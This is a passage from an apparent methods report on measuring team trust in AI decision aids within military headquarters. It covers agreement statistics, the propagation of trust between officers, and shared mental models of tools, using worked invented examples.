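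Researchers commonly require an r_wg of at least 0.70 before they average the answers, but this threshold is a convention. Whether a staff passes it can depend on the variance assumed for random answers. Suppose six officers answer 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Their variance is 1.1, so with σ² = 4 their r_wg is 0.73 and they pass. But perhaps officers in this headquarters never go below 4 when they rate a tool that the commander likes. Random answers would then fall on only four points, with a variance of (16 − 1) / 12 = 1.25, and r_wg would be 0.12. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the answers and report the result under both assumptions.

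Longer questionnaires raise a further difficulty. For a scale of J items, analysts first average the members' variance across the items and compute r = 1 − (average s²) / σ². They then use

r_wg(J) = J × r / (J × r + 1 − r)

With 12 items and an r of 0.5, r_wg(J) is 6 / 6.5 = 0.92. The length of the scale makes moderate agreement on each item look excellent overall. The formula also fails when a team is split. If Staff B showed the same pattern on all 12 items, r would be −0.8 and r_wg(J) would be 1.23, above the index's maximum of 1. Software that caps the result at 1 would report the most divided staff as unanimous. Checking the single-item values first avoids this error.

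### Comparing several staffs

Since r_wg describes one staff at a time, it says nothing about whether staffs differ from one another. For that, researchers use two intraclass correlations, which compare the variation between teams with the variation inside them. The mean square between staffs, MSB, is large when staff averages lie far apart. If every staff has k members, MSB equals k times the variance of those averages. The mean square within staffs, MSW, is then the average of the staffs' own variances. The formulas are

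ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

In another invented case, several staffs of six people give an MSB of 4 and an MSW of 1. Then

ICC(1) = (4 − 1) / (4 + 5 × 1) = 0.33

ICC(2) = (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

ICC(1) estimates how much of the variation in individual answers is associated with differences between staffs, here a third. ICC(2) estimates the reliability of the staff averages. A value of 0.75 suggests that surveying six other comparable officers from each staff would produce averages that rank the staffs in a similar order.

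ICC(2) rises with team size even when ICC(1) stays the same. If a tenth of the variation lies between headquarters and each has 40 respondents, ICC(2) is (40 × 0.1) / (1 + 39 × 0.1) = 0.82. The averages would then be reliable enough to rank the headquarters, although an evaluator could infer very little about an officer's trust from the officer's headquarters.

Intraclass correlations cannot replace r_wg. If Staff A and Staff B were the whole sample, their equal averages would make MSB 0, while MSW would be 3.6. ICC(1) would be −0.2, and ICC(2) would require division by zero. An evaluator who looked only at these results would miss that the members of Staff A agree completely. In a single headquarters, an evaluator can treat the sections as the teams, although a few sections give only a rough estimate. Some statistics packages also use the label ICC(2) for a different coefficient, so checking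 the formula is worthwhile.

### When disagreement is the finding

If a staff fails the test of agreement, the evaluator should not report its average as the staff's trust. The answers may still be the survey's most useful result, because they show that the staff has no common view of the tool. The standard deviation (the square root of s²) is a convenient measure of this trust dispersion. It is 0 in Staff A and 2.7 in Staff B.

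Neither the standard deviation nor r_wg shows how a team's answers are split. A staff that answers 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6 has almost the same r_wg as one that answers 2, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 (0.325 and 0.333). The first is evenly divided, while the second has a single sceptic, who may be wrong or may be the only person who has checked the bot's work. With teams this small, the evaluator should plot every answer.

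The next step is to find out which groups within the team disagree. Suppose that in Staff B, the two officers who prompt the bot rate it 1, the two who edit its drafts rate it 4, and the two who read the finished summaries rate it 7. Each pair agrees perfectly, so all the disagreement is between roles. The commander then needs to hear the result for each role, including the awkward finding that officers who work less directly with the bot have more confidence in it. If the disagreement were between the day and night shifts instead, the evaluator would do better to compare how each shift checks drafts.

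In *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush propose that how well a team works with AI depends on the dispersion of trust, or how much it varies between members, as well as on its average. They expect members of one team to trust the same AI to different degrees because their understanding, experience and dispositions differ. When members trust the AI unequally, they judge its recommendations differently, and the team may find it harder to agree and may make worse decisions. Earlier research they cite on human teams found that large differences in trust were associated with worse performance.

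Their last proposition concerns psychological safety, the shared belief that a person can raise a doubt or admit a mistake without embarrassment or punishment. They expect it to protect a team from the harm of dispersion. In a safe team, the officer who rates the bot 1 explains why, the officer who rates it 7 has to answer, and both may learn something about the tool. Without that safety, the sceptic keeps quiet and the disagreement remains.

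An evaluator with enough staffs could test this with the equation

P = b₀ + b₁M + b₂D + b₃S + b₄(D × S)

where P is a staff's performance, M its average trust, D the dispersion and S its psychological safety. One extra point of dispersion changes performance by b₂ + b₄S. The proposal implies that b₄ is positive, so that dispersion does less harm, or even some good, where safety is high. Each staff supplies only one line of data, which makes the test expensive.

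Nols and colleagues present no data of their own, but they suggest that members of a team with dispersed trust may monitor one another more closely, which is a reason to doubt that dispersion is harmful. In a headquarters, that monitoring could help staff catch an invented control measure before the order goes out. Dispersion might then slow the staff down but make their orders more accurate, so a test has to record time and errors separately.

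### A matrix of who trusts whom

A single score is even less informative when the commander wants to know how much officers trust each other as well as the tool. An alternative is to keep every rating in a matrix, with one row per rater and one column per person, tool or product rated. The example below is invented and uses a 7-point scale.

| Rater | S2 officer | S3 officer | S4 officer | Intelligence bot | Bot summaries checked by the S2 |
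|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 officer | – | 6 | 6 | 3 | – |
| S3 officer | 7 | – | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| S4 officer | 3 | 6 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Commander | 6 | 6 | 5 | Never used | 6 |

The average of all 15 ratings is 5.1, which suggests a fairly trusting headquarters. The separate ratings are more useful. The S2 officer, who works with the bot every day, rates it 3, while the S3 officer rates it 6. The S3 may be crediting the bot with the S2's corrections, and might not be careful enough with an unchecked summary. The commander has no opinion of the bot but rates both the checked summaries and the S2 officer 6, so the commander's confidence may rest mostly on the officer.

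The S2 gives the S4 a 6, and the S4 gives the S2 a 3. The pair's average of 4.5 would describe neither officer's view. The S4 also gives the bot and the checked summaries low ratings. The S4 may dislike the section's work in general, or may have received a bad summary once. A short interview would be a faster way to find out which than more statistics.

Ratings in a matrix are not independent, because a generous officer rates everyone highly and an officer with a good reputation gets high ratings from everyone. For larger groups, analysts can use the social relations model, which divides each rating into the rater's general tendency, the rated person's general reputation, and what is specific to that pair. Four officers are too few for this model, so the table above is best read cell by cell.

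A full matrix for a large staff would take too long to fill in, so officers should rate only the colleagues whose products they use. A captain is also unlikely to give the executive officer a low rating if the form goes back through the executive officer's inbox. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore hold the raw answers, and the commander should see only a version of the matrix that does not identify the raters. In a small staff, removing the details that identify raters may leave very little to show the commander.

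*Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) addresses the related problem of how people's trust in individual agents combines into trust in a team. Simple averaging gives every member equal weight. But in a headquarters, one distrusted officer in a post that every order passes through could lower confidence in the whole staff more than several distrusted officers elsewhere.

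### What the existing questionnaires can support

The Army Research Laboratory has produced the nearest thing to a ready-made military package. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes software that sends questionnaires to a team's laptops, tablets or phones at chosen moments and displays the results almost immediately. It can show one person's trust in another, a person's trust in the team, and a team-level score that combines individual answers. It also analyses communication. The developers planned it around a 14-person laboratory for vehicle crews and hoped to extend it to other kinds of team.

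The toolkit came with ten trust scales, four of which measure propensity, a person's general readiness to trust people or technology. Kohn and colleagues explain that propensity is fairly stable and loses influence as the person gains experience with a particular system. These four scales could help explain why officers disagree about a new bot in its first week, but they do not measure trust in that bot. The other six cover a particular system or a person's work with it, and range from a 5-item scale for robots to a 40-item scale for intelligent systems. One of these is the 12-item checklist by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues from 2000, one of the most widely used scales in the field.

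Individuals' answers on these scales can be combined into a valid team score only if the evaluator chooses a composition model and tests agreement. The display makes this easy to forget, because it colours high trust green, medium trust yellow to orange and low trust red. Staff A and Staff B have the same average, so they would get the same colour. Neubauer and colleagues want users to notice trust that is too high as well as too low, but colouring high trust green suggests that it is not a problem.

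One of the ten, the *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* (Rosemarie Yagoda and Douglas Gillan, 2012), does include items about the team, such as "Team planning is dependable." Others ask about the operator, the supervisor, the task and the physical environment. The team items could be useful in a headquarters, but an overall score would mix confidence in colleagues with confidence in everything else the scale covers. An officer might give a lower score because of physical conditions, such as a flooded headquarters tent, without trusting colleagues any less.

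The scales also differ in what they measure. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found this for two scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, using a method that tests which items belong together. If two headquarters use different scales, or one headquarters changes scales halfway through a study, the difference between the averages cannot be read as a difference in trust.

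Most of the evidence behind the established scales comes from people unlike a headquarters staff. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that researchers validated them mainly on civilians and on young military personnel with little operational experience. Their own team at the Army's Armaments Center therefore wrote a new questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons and collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

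- 13 in a tabletop wargame
- 10 at a demonstration of drones
- 26 in a virtual environment
- 18 in force-on-force exercises with simulated munitions
- 23 at an event that linked new equipment in a common network
- 24 at live-fire trials, 18 with an armed drone and 6 with an armed four-legged robot

The questionnaire included questions about whether soldiers would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. It mixed ratings from 1 to 5 with true-or-false questions and short answers. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of items that people answered in similar ways. The data came from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the networking event, which had 67 participants in all, a small number for this method.

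The analysis produced four factors. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another concerned negligence and danger, and a third compared the device with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and they partly blame confusing questions and questions that covered two things at once.

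They report no team score, and a questionnaire with this structure would be a poor basis for one, because averaging its items would combine a soldier's view of whether a device works with that soldier's fear of it. However, eleven of the soldiers in the force-on-force exercises belonged to one platoon and answered before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. With better items, an evaluator could use that design to see whether members of a unit converge in their trust as they gain experience. The results would still concern a weapon used by a platoon, which is very different from a drafting tool used in a headquarters.

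Brewer, Baker and colleagues applied team trust measures to crews who worked with an armed unmanned vehicle at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Those crews are closer to a real team than strangers in a laboratory. But crew members work with the same vehicle in the same fight, while staff sections may see a tool's output hours apart and in different documents.

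Before relying on a trust scale over a long exercise, an evaluator needs to know whether it is sensitive, meaning that scores move when trust changes. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a scenario where a robot helped with COVID-19 triage, and found all three equally sensitive. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) re-examines sensitivity because surveys written for human teams or for automation may miss what is distinctive about teams that include both. The publishers later issued a corrigendum to the 2025 study, which anyone using its figures should also read. Even if a scale registers every officer's change in trust, the team average can be meaningless when those changes go in opposite directions.

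If a single question is sensitive enough, a headquarters can ask it often. Ficke and colleagues asked participants one every ten minutes during an hour-long simulated search and rescue mission. They also gave a longer scale before the mission, halfway through and at the end, using only the eight of its 16 items that concern competence. They chose this scale because its items can refer to one teammate or to the whole team. They wrote the single question themselves and planned to use it, along with the longer scale, to check new measures based on behaviour and physiology. Kohn and colleagues complain that newcomers to the field too often use their own unvalidated measures, so an evaluator who borrows the question should first compare its results with those of the longer scale. Each team in the search and rescue study contained one person and several machines, so the study could not measure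 disagreement between people. A headquarters could adapt the design by asking one question about each important tool at every shift change and giving the longer scale before and after the exercise, calculating r_wg for every section each time.

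## Measuring how trust passes from one staff member to another

Many officers in a headquarters hold firm opinions about AI tools they have never used. A trust matrix records those opinions on a given day, but not where they came from. To find out whether an officer got an opinion from a colleague, an evaluator needs repeated ratings, a record of who spoke to whom, and a way to rule out other explanations.

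### How an officer forms a view of an unfamiliar tool

The most obvious way trust passes between staff members is through what they say to each other. If an S2 officer mentions at a shift change that the intelligence bot reported a nonexistent battalion last night, everyone in earshot has a reason to doubt the bot. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, includes reputation, and the gossip that contributes to it, among the things trust depends on. The committee expected this social side of trust to matter more as AI systems work with more autonomy.

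Lushenko described trust "by proxy", which comes from watching colleagues use a tool. Distrust can spread in the same way. If the logistics chief reworks every march time a tool produces, others may come to doubt the tool, even if she says nothing about it. An officer may also adopt a view because of the rank of the person who holds it.

*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports two studies of how a human teammate affects a person's trust in an AI. The first was an online experiment about an AI without a body, with participants who had work experience. The second observed how people with an incentive to do well behaved towards an AI with a body. Both found a strong relationship: the more the teammate trusted the AI, the more the participant did. This relationship disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy. The second study was observational, so on its own it cannot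 show that the teammate's trust caused the participant's.

### The TIP model

Guo, Yang and Shi (2024) developed the trust inference and propagation (TIP) model, which uses equations to describe how trust passes between teammates. They designed it for teams of several people and several robots because earlier models mostly dealt with one person and one robot. The model distinguishes direct experience, which a person gets by working with a robot, from indirect experience, which comes through a teammate.

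The model represents an officer's trust in a tool as a beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers set its shape: a grows with good experience and b with bad experience. The average of the curve is

t = a / (a + b)

An officer with a = 3 and b = 1 has an average trust of 0.75, and so does one with a = 30 and b = 10, so a questionnaire given once would record the same score for both. The second officer's curve is much narrower because it is based on more experience. If one bad result adds 1 to b, the first officer's trust falls to 3 / 5 = 0.60 and the second's only to 30 / 41 = 0.73.

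After direct experience, the update is

new a = a + s × p

new b = b + f × q

Here p measures how far the tool succeeded on this occasion, and q measures how far it failed. The weights s and f describe how strongly this officer responds to success and failure.

After hearing from a colleague, the officer compares the colleague's trust in the tool, v, with their own trust, t. The officer's trust in the colleague, c, determines how much the difference counts. If the colleague trusts the tool more than the officer does,

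new a = a + g × c × (v − t)

If the colleague trusts it less,

new b = b + h × c × (t − v)

The weights g and h describe how strongly the officer responds to a colleague's higher or lower opinion.

A hypothetical plans officer has used the intelligence bot for some time and starts with a = 6 and b = 4, so t = 0.60. The bot then gives her a summary that puts an enemy company on the wrong side of a river. This is a complete failure, so p = 0 and q = 1. Her f is 2, so her b rises to 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 and her trust falls to 6 / 12 = 0.50.

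Next she talks to the S2 officer, who trusts the bot at 0.90. She trusts the S2 officer at 0.80, and her g is 5. Her a rises by

5 × 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 1.6

Her trust in the bot is now 7.6 / 13.6 = 0.56. The conversation has restored a little over half of the trust she had lost, although the bot has done nothing to justify the increase. If she had trusted the S2 officer at 0.20, her trust in the bot would have risen only to 0.52.

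Suppose a newly arrived officer hears the same opinion. He has never used the bot and starts with a = 1 and b = 1, so his trust is also 0.50. With the same weights and the same trust in the S2 officer, his a rises to 2.6 and his trust to 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72. His trust rises almost four times as much as the plans officer's did, because he has no experience of his own to weigh against the opinion. If the model is right, a colleague's opinion has the most effect on staff who have too little experience with the bot to check it.

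The equations also have some odd consequences. If the new officer hears the same opinion from the same S2 officer the next day, his trust rises again, to 0.77, although he has learned nothing new. A colleague's opinion that exactly matches his own has no effect, whereas in practice agreement often makes people more confident. Praise from a colleague he does not trust has little effect on his trust in the tool and cannot lower it. This last property fits the results of *You, Me, and the AI*, in which the relationship disappeared rather than reversed.

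### How well the model has done in tests

Guo and colleagues tested TIP with 30 people in 15 pairs, each of which carried out a search and detection task with two drones. The model tracked changes in participants' trust well and significantly outperformed a baseline model. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small. Before using TIP, a headquarters would want to know how many points its trust predictions are off by, and how much larger the error is when g and h are set to zero, which removes the influence of colleagues' opinions. The comparison should use ratings that were not used to fit either version, because extra weights almost always improve the fit to the ratings used to set them.

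The model was tested on pairs working with robots, not on staffs using language models. A person searching with a drone can often find out soon afterwards whether the drone was right, but a staff officer may never learn that a paragraph in an order was wrong, and would then count the paragraph as a success. In a staff of 40, an officer may also hear several conflicting opinions of the same bot in one day, some of them third-hand.

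A later experiment raises a question about the role of c. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers, using 64 participants. Over 15 sessions, each pair made decisions in a simulated threat-detection task, with suggestions from two drones that differed in reliability. Participants rated both the drones they had used and those they knew only through their partner. Trust in the drones passed between partners in both groups. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but the amount of trust passed on did not differ significantly between the groups.

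On a simple reading of TIP, the friends' opinions should have counted for more. The experiment may have been too small to detect the difference, or trusting a friend may be different from trusting the friend's judgement of a drone. A headquarters questionnaire should therefore include a question on how far an officer trusts the S2 officer's judgement of the bot, because a general question about the S2 officer may measure little more than friendship.

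### Experiments with a teammate who spreads trust or distrust

Researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether people influenced each other or were simply alike, so some control what one teammate says. Simulated missions with a remotely piloted aircraft work well for this. A navigator plans the route, a pilot sets speed and altitude, and a third crew member photographs the targets. The pilot has to fly at a height that suits the camera, so the crew must keep communicating, which they do by text chat. Researchers can script one crew member, a human or a supposed AI, to spread trust or distrust through messages and actions.

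Duan and colleagues used a simulation of this kind to study two connected teams in different parts of the United States. Each team had two people and an AI, and 40 people took part. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their view of the AI by working with it, while between teams they were more easily swayed by bad reports. They also favoured their own side when judging the teams and the person spreading the opinion.

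In TIP's terms, the first result suggests that h is larger than g. In a headquarters, a complaint about a bot might spread between sections faster than news of the fix. This is a guess, because staff members know each other and can walk over to ask. The 40 participants were also not independent cases, since people in connected teams influence one another.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, studied the same problem by interviewing 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams. They asked what happened when a teammate, human or AI, spread trust or distrust of an AI. A teammate whom people considered trustworthy could speed up the spread through both social and cognitive processes. Interviews can reveal reasons that a rating leaves out, such as whether a person found a complaint convincing or merely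 went along with it. They are less reliable for judging the size of the effect, because people don't always know what changed their minds.

*Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) uses a design that a headquarters could adapt for an exercise. In a resource-allocation game, 42 participants worked with an AI and a human teammate who was secretly working for the researchers and had been trained to express high, neutral or low trust in the AI. The neutral version provides a baseline for judging whether praise raised participants' trust, criticism lowered it, or both.

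### Influence, similarity and shared experience

Suppose two officers who work closely together both rate their trust in a bot at 2 out of 7. One may have persuaded the other. They may also have been sceptical before they met, and been assigned to the same section because both had a technical background. Or both may have been at the briefing where the bot's map was wrong. All three explanations would produce similar scores, but they need different remedies, and correcting a rumour will help only if one officer persuaded the other.

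*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) shows how easily the third explanation can look like the first. Teams in a remotely piloted aircraft simulation worked with a supposedly autonomous teammate played by a person. Trust in this teammate fell over time in low-, medium- and high-performing teams. Members of a team could have grown more similar in their distrust simply because they all worked with the same teammate.

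An invented example shows how large the error can be. Some members of a staff of 24 see a bot get a unit's location wrong. The evaluator has everyone's ratings from the day before and the day after, and knows who saw the mistake and who discussed the bot with someone who had.

| | Discussed it | Did not discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the failure | 10 officers, average change −2.6 | 2 officers, average change −2.0 |
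| Did not see it | 2 officers, average change −1.2 | 10 officers, average change −0.3 |

The 12 officers who discussed the failure lowered their ratings of the bot by an average of 2.4 points, and the 12 who did not lowered theirs by 0.6. This difference of 1.8 points only partly reflects the influence of conversation, because most of those who talked had also seen the failure. The difference between those who talked and those who did not is 0.6 points among officers who saw the failure and 0.9 among those who did not see it. The overall difference is therefore two to three times as large as the difference between officers with the same experience.

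Even these smaller figures may be too high, because people choose whom they talk to. An officer who already has doubts may seek out the colleague who complains the most. Ratings from before the tool arrived, or at least from before the conversation, help with this problem. With enough of them, an evaluator can fit an equation for the change in an officer's rating:

change = b₀ + b₁ × C × (V − T) + b₂F + b₃U

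T is the officer's earlier rating and V is the colleague's earlier rating. C is the officer's trust in the colleague's judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. F is 1 if the officer saw the tool fail and 0 otherwise, and U is the number of times the officer has used the tool since the earlier rating. A positive b₁ means that officers' ratings tend to move towards those of colleagues they trust, after allowing for whether the officers saw the tool fail and how often they used it.

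This equation can show influence where there was none. An officer who ticked 2 by mistake will probably give a higher rating next time, whoever they have spoken to. Since most colleagues' ratings are above 2, the officer will seem to have moved towards them. The evaluator can test for this by replacing V with the rating of a colleague the officer had no contact with. If b₁ stays about the same, the equation is not measuring influence.

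Random assignment is the stronger remedy. During an exercise, the evaluator could give a randomly chosen half of the officers a colleague's true account of a bot's recent errors, and the other half a neutral description of what the bot does. The two halves should be alike on average in background and in what they have seen. Officers will talk to each other afterwards, so the evaluator has to collect the second rating quickly. The colleague's account should be true, because officers could go on believing a false rumour about a working tool after the exercise ends.

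### The data a headquarters would need

A study of this kind depends more on the timing of the records than on the length of the questionnaire. The evaluator needs to collect:

- Each officer's rating of a named tool and version, before the exercise and at regular intervals during it.
- The times at which each officer used the tool, and whether its outputs were right.
- The time of each known failure and the names of those who saw it.
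- Who discussed the tool with whom, when, and whether the remark was favourable.
- Each officer's trust in the judgement of the colleagues they discussed it with.
- Section, shift and previous experience with similar tools, so that the evaluator can compare like with like.

The conversations are the hardest part to record. Message logs leave out informal spoken conversations, and recording a whole headquarters would make officers more careful about what they say. At each shift change, officers could fill in a short form on whether anyone had said anything about the tool, who it was, and whether it made them trust the tool more or less. They will forget some remarks, but researchers can use a map of the headquarters' communication network to see where to look for the missing ones.

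TIP has six unknown numbers for each officer and tool (the starting values of a and b, and the four weights), so ten days of daily ratings would be barely enough to fit it for one officer. An evaluator would do better to assume that officers have similar weights and fit the model to all of them together, or to use the simpler equation above. Twenty officers would supply 200 daily ratings in ten days, but the results would still describe only one headquarters.

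### When the source is a superior

Research on rank itself is scarce. The nearest evidence comes from *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), part of a larger project on using a four-legged robot, Spot, in military training. One person operated the robot for the team. Team members who trusted the operator more also tended to trust and rely on the robot more, and were more willing to use it again. The study suggests that improving trust in the operator may be a good way to build confidence in the robot. But the correlation could also arise because a robot that works well makes its operator look competent. The operator also isn't necessarily a superior, since a junior soldier can control the robot.

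The influence of a superior's opinion is harder to measure than that of a colleague's, because officers may repeat a superior's opinion on a questionnaire without believing it. Suppose the commander praises the intelligence bot at the evening update, and the staff's average rating of it rises from 4.0 to 5.2 overnight. If officers still check 80 percent of its summaries against the original reports, they may have changed only their questionnaire answers. If checking falls to 50 percent, the remark has probably changed how they work, though the evaluator should first rule out a lack of time. Ratings that the commander cannot trace to individuals would help to show whether the officers' opinions have changed too.

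The commander's remark also reaches everyone at once. The ratings of 20 officers may move together, and the index of agreement may rise, even though no officer has influenced another. Counting this as 20 independent cases of influence would be a mistake, because they all follow from one remark. An evaluator could learn more if the commander spoke to the day shift in the morning and to the night shift the next day. The night shift would then serve as a comparison for a few hours, if its officers gave their ratings before the handover, when the day shift could tell them what the commander had said.

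## Testing whether staff members understand the AI in the same way

Two officers can give a bot the same trust rating while believing different things about it. Suppose both rate the intelligence bot 6 out of 7, but one believes it reads every spot report as soon as the report arrives, while the other knows it reads only the reports a clerk has uploaded and that nobody uploads any between midnight and four. At five in the morning, they will draw different conclusions from a summary that lists no enemy movement, and nobody could predict this from their trust ratings.

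### What officers need to know about a decision aid

A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. In 1990 the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas extended the idea to teams to explain how expert crews coordinate while barely speaking. Team members have a shared mental model when they understand a task, team or tool in similar ways. According to Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a shared mental model can cover the equipment, the task, the team members and the interactions between them.

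For a decision aid, an evaluator can turn this list into five questions:

- What does the tool do? It may search, summarise or calculate, or it may only produce text.
- What data does it have, and how old are they?
- How does it fail? It may leave out reports, count a vehicle twice or invent a unit.
- Who may use its output, and in which products?
- Who checks the output, and against what?

Developers and testers can answer the questions about functions, data and failures. The answers about use and checking depend on the headquarters' own procedures and can change when one officer goes on leave.

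### Ways of finding out what officers believe

In a relatedness rating task, an officer sees two concepts at a time, such as "march time" and "terrain data", and rates how closely they are connected in the tool's work. The ratings reveal how the officer organises knowledge, and the approved answer is hard to guess. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Ayoko and Chua used this method with servicemen in combat teams, who rated how closely statements about equipment, procedures and the task were related, and did the same for statements about the team. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1) / 2 for n concepts. At ten seconds a pair, ten concepts (45 pairs) take about seven and a half minutes, and twenty concepts (190 pairs) take more than half an hour.

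In card sorting, the officer puts cards naming related concepts into the same pile. This is quicker, but the piles don't show why the officer grouped the cards that way. In concept mapping, the officer arranges the concepts in a meaningful sequence, for example from the prompt through the draft and the checks to the published order. This suits questions about who checks what, although someone who knows the procedures has to score each map.

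Scenario questions describe a situation and ask what follows from it. For example, a question might say that the bot's 0500 summary lists no enemy vehicles north of the river and that drones could not fly there overnight, then ask what the officer can conclude about the north bank. The right answer is nothing, because nobody looked. An officer who answers that the bank is clear has misunderstood what data the bot has. Officers can answer three such questions during a shift change, and they can see the point of them. But three questions cover little, and they need a good answer key. If a question asks what the tool would produce, the evaluator can build the key by running the same input through the tool several times, since a language model's output varies from run to run.

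*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) compared the main methods in a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 23 studies of how similar team members' models were. The table gives the average correlations of this similarity with teamwork (behaviour such as coordinating, planning and helping one another) and with performance, after correction for unreliable measurement. The number of correlations behind each average is in brackets.

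| Method | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Card sorting and concept maps | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires with rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Analysis of members' own descriptions | One study only | 0.56 (2) |

Teams whose members had a more similar understanding tended to perform better, with an overall correlation of 0.33, and this held whichever method researchers used to measure similarity. Similarity predicted teamwork only when the method showed how a person's knowledge is organised. The highest correlation, 0.56, comes from just 47 teams, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods.

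They also point out that card sorts and paired ratings are least practical in military, medical and disaster work, where shared mental models probably matter most. A headquarters could therefore use relatedness ratings with about ten concepts before and after an exercise, and scenario questions during it.

### Comparing two officers' networks

The Pathfinder method turns one person's relatedness ratings into a network of the most important links. It treats the ratings as distances, with closely related concepts near each other. It keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect route is shorter. Under the settings researchers usually choose, the length of a route is the length of its longest step.

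Suppose an officer rates "march time" and "vehicle speed" at 7 out of 7 for relatedness, "vehicle speed" and "road condition" at 6, and "march time" and "road condition" at 4. Subtracting each rating from 8 gives distances of 1, 2 and 4. The longest step on the route from march time to road condition through vehicle speed is 2, which is shorter than the direct distance of 4, so Pathfinder removes the direct link. This suggests that the officer connects road condition with march time through its effect on speed.

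To compare two officers, the evaluator divides the number of links they share by the number of distinct links in the two networks together:

similarity = shared links / (links in A + links in B − shared links)

If one network has 10 links, the other has 12, and 6 appear in both, the result is

6 / (10 + 12 − 6) = 6 / 16 = 0.375

Adding 10 and 12 counts the shared links twice, so they are subtracted once. The result ranges from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (identical networks). Many studies report Pathfinder's own index, C, which makes a similar comparison for each concept and then averages the results. The two indices can give different values, so a report should name the one it uses.

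A similarity of 0.375 is hard to interpret without knowing how many concepts the officers rated. With 10 concepts there are 45 possible links, and two networks of 10 and 12 links drawn at random would share about 10 × 12 / 45 = 2.7 of them, for a similarity of about 0.14. With 8 concepts there are 28 possible links, and random networks of the same size would have a similarity of about 0.24. The officers' 0.375 is therefore well above chance if they rated 10 concepts, but closer to chance if they rated 8.

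The usual team score is the average similarity across all pairs of members, which for a section of six officers means 15 pairs. Like an average trust rating, this score can hide a division between groups. If similarity is 0.6 within both the intelligence and logistics sections but 0.2 between them, the problem is what the two sections have told each other about the tool.

### When officers agree on a mistake

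Similarity measures whether officers hold the same beliefs, and accuracy measures whether those beliefs are right. Suppose two logistics officers agree that a language model calculates march times from terrain data. The model actually has no terrain data and writes a plausible time based on the text of the order. Both officers check the distance in the prompt but not the effect of a steep road, because they think the model has allowed for it, so having one review the other's work would not catch the error.

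To measure accuracy, the evaluator compares each officer's network with a reference network drawn up by the tool's developers and people who have tested it. Suppose the two officers have identical networks of 8 links, which include 5 of the 9 links in the reference network. Their similarity to each other is 1, but the accuracy of each is 5 / (8 + 9 − 5) = 0.42. A third officer also has 8 links, including 7 of the reference links, so his accuracy is 7 / 10 = 0.70. He shares only 4 links with each of his colleagues, so his similarity to each is 4 / 12 = 0.33.

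The average similarity of the three pairs is 0.56. If the third officer leaves, the average rises to 1, even though the section has lost the only person who understands the tool reasonably well. A commander who saw only the similarity scores might think the section had improved.

An accuracy score can also give a dangerous error about terrain data the same weight as a trivial one. The evaluator should separately check the few links where an error could cause harm. The evaluator must also record the tool's version with the reference network, because an update that connects the model to route-planning software could make the two officers right.

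Researchers have studied accuracy less than similarity. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus left out studies that only compared members with an expert, so their correlation of 0.33 is not evidence about accuracy. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), earlier studies found that people with more accurate perceptions of AI agents tended to perform better in teams with them.

### Who checks what

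A headquarters divides its work, so its sections need different knowledge. The S2 officer should know how the intelligence bot merges duplicate spot reports. The S4 officer doesn't need that detail, but should know that the bot sometimes counts vehicles twice and whom to ask about a doubtful figure. Teaching all 40 members of a staff everything about every tool would waste time and might still leave them with incompatible expectations. For example, even if the S2 and S3 officers both understand the bot well, the S2 may send out a rough vehicle count expecting the S3 to verify it, while the S3 assumes that anything from the S2 is already verified.

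Psychologists call this division of knowledge, together with the members' awareness of who knows what, a transactive memory system. According to Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, many studies measure it with a questionnaire by Kyle Lewis, which asks for members' beliefs about the team's specialisation, credibility and coordination. An officer could rate all three highly and still be wrong about who checks march times. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) treats how people and AI agents represent each other's knowledge and skills as a core research problem. Its framework is theoretical, so a headquarters has to write its own test.

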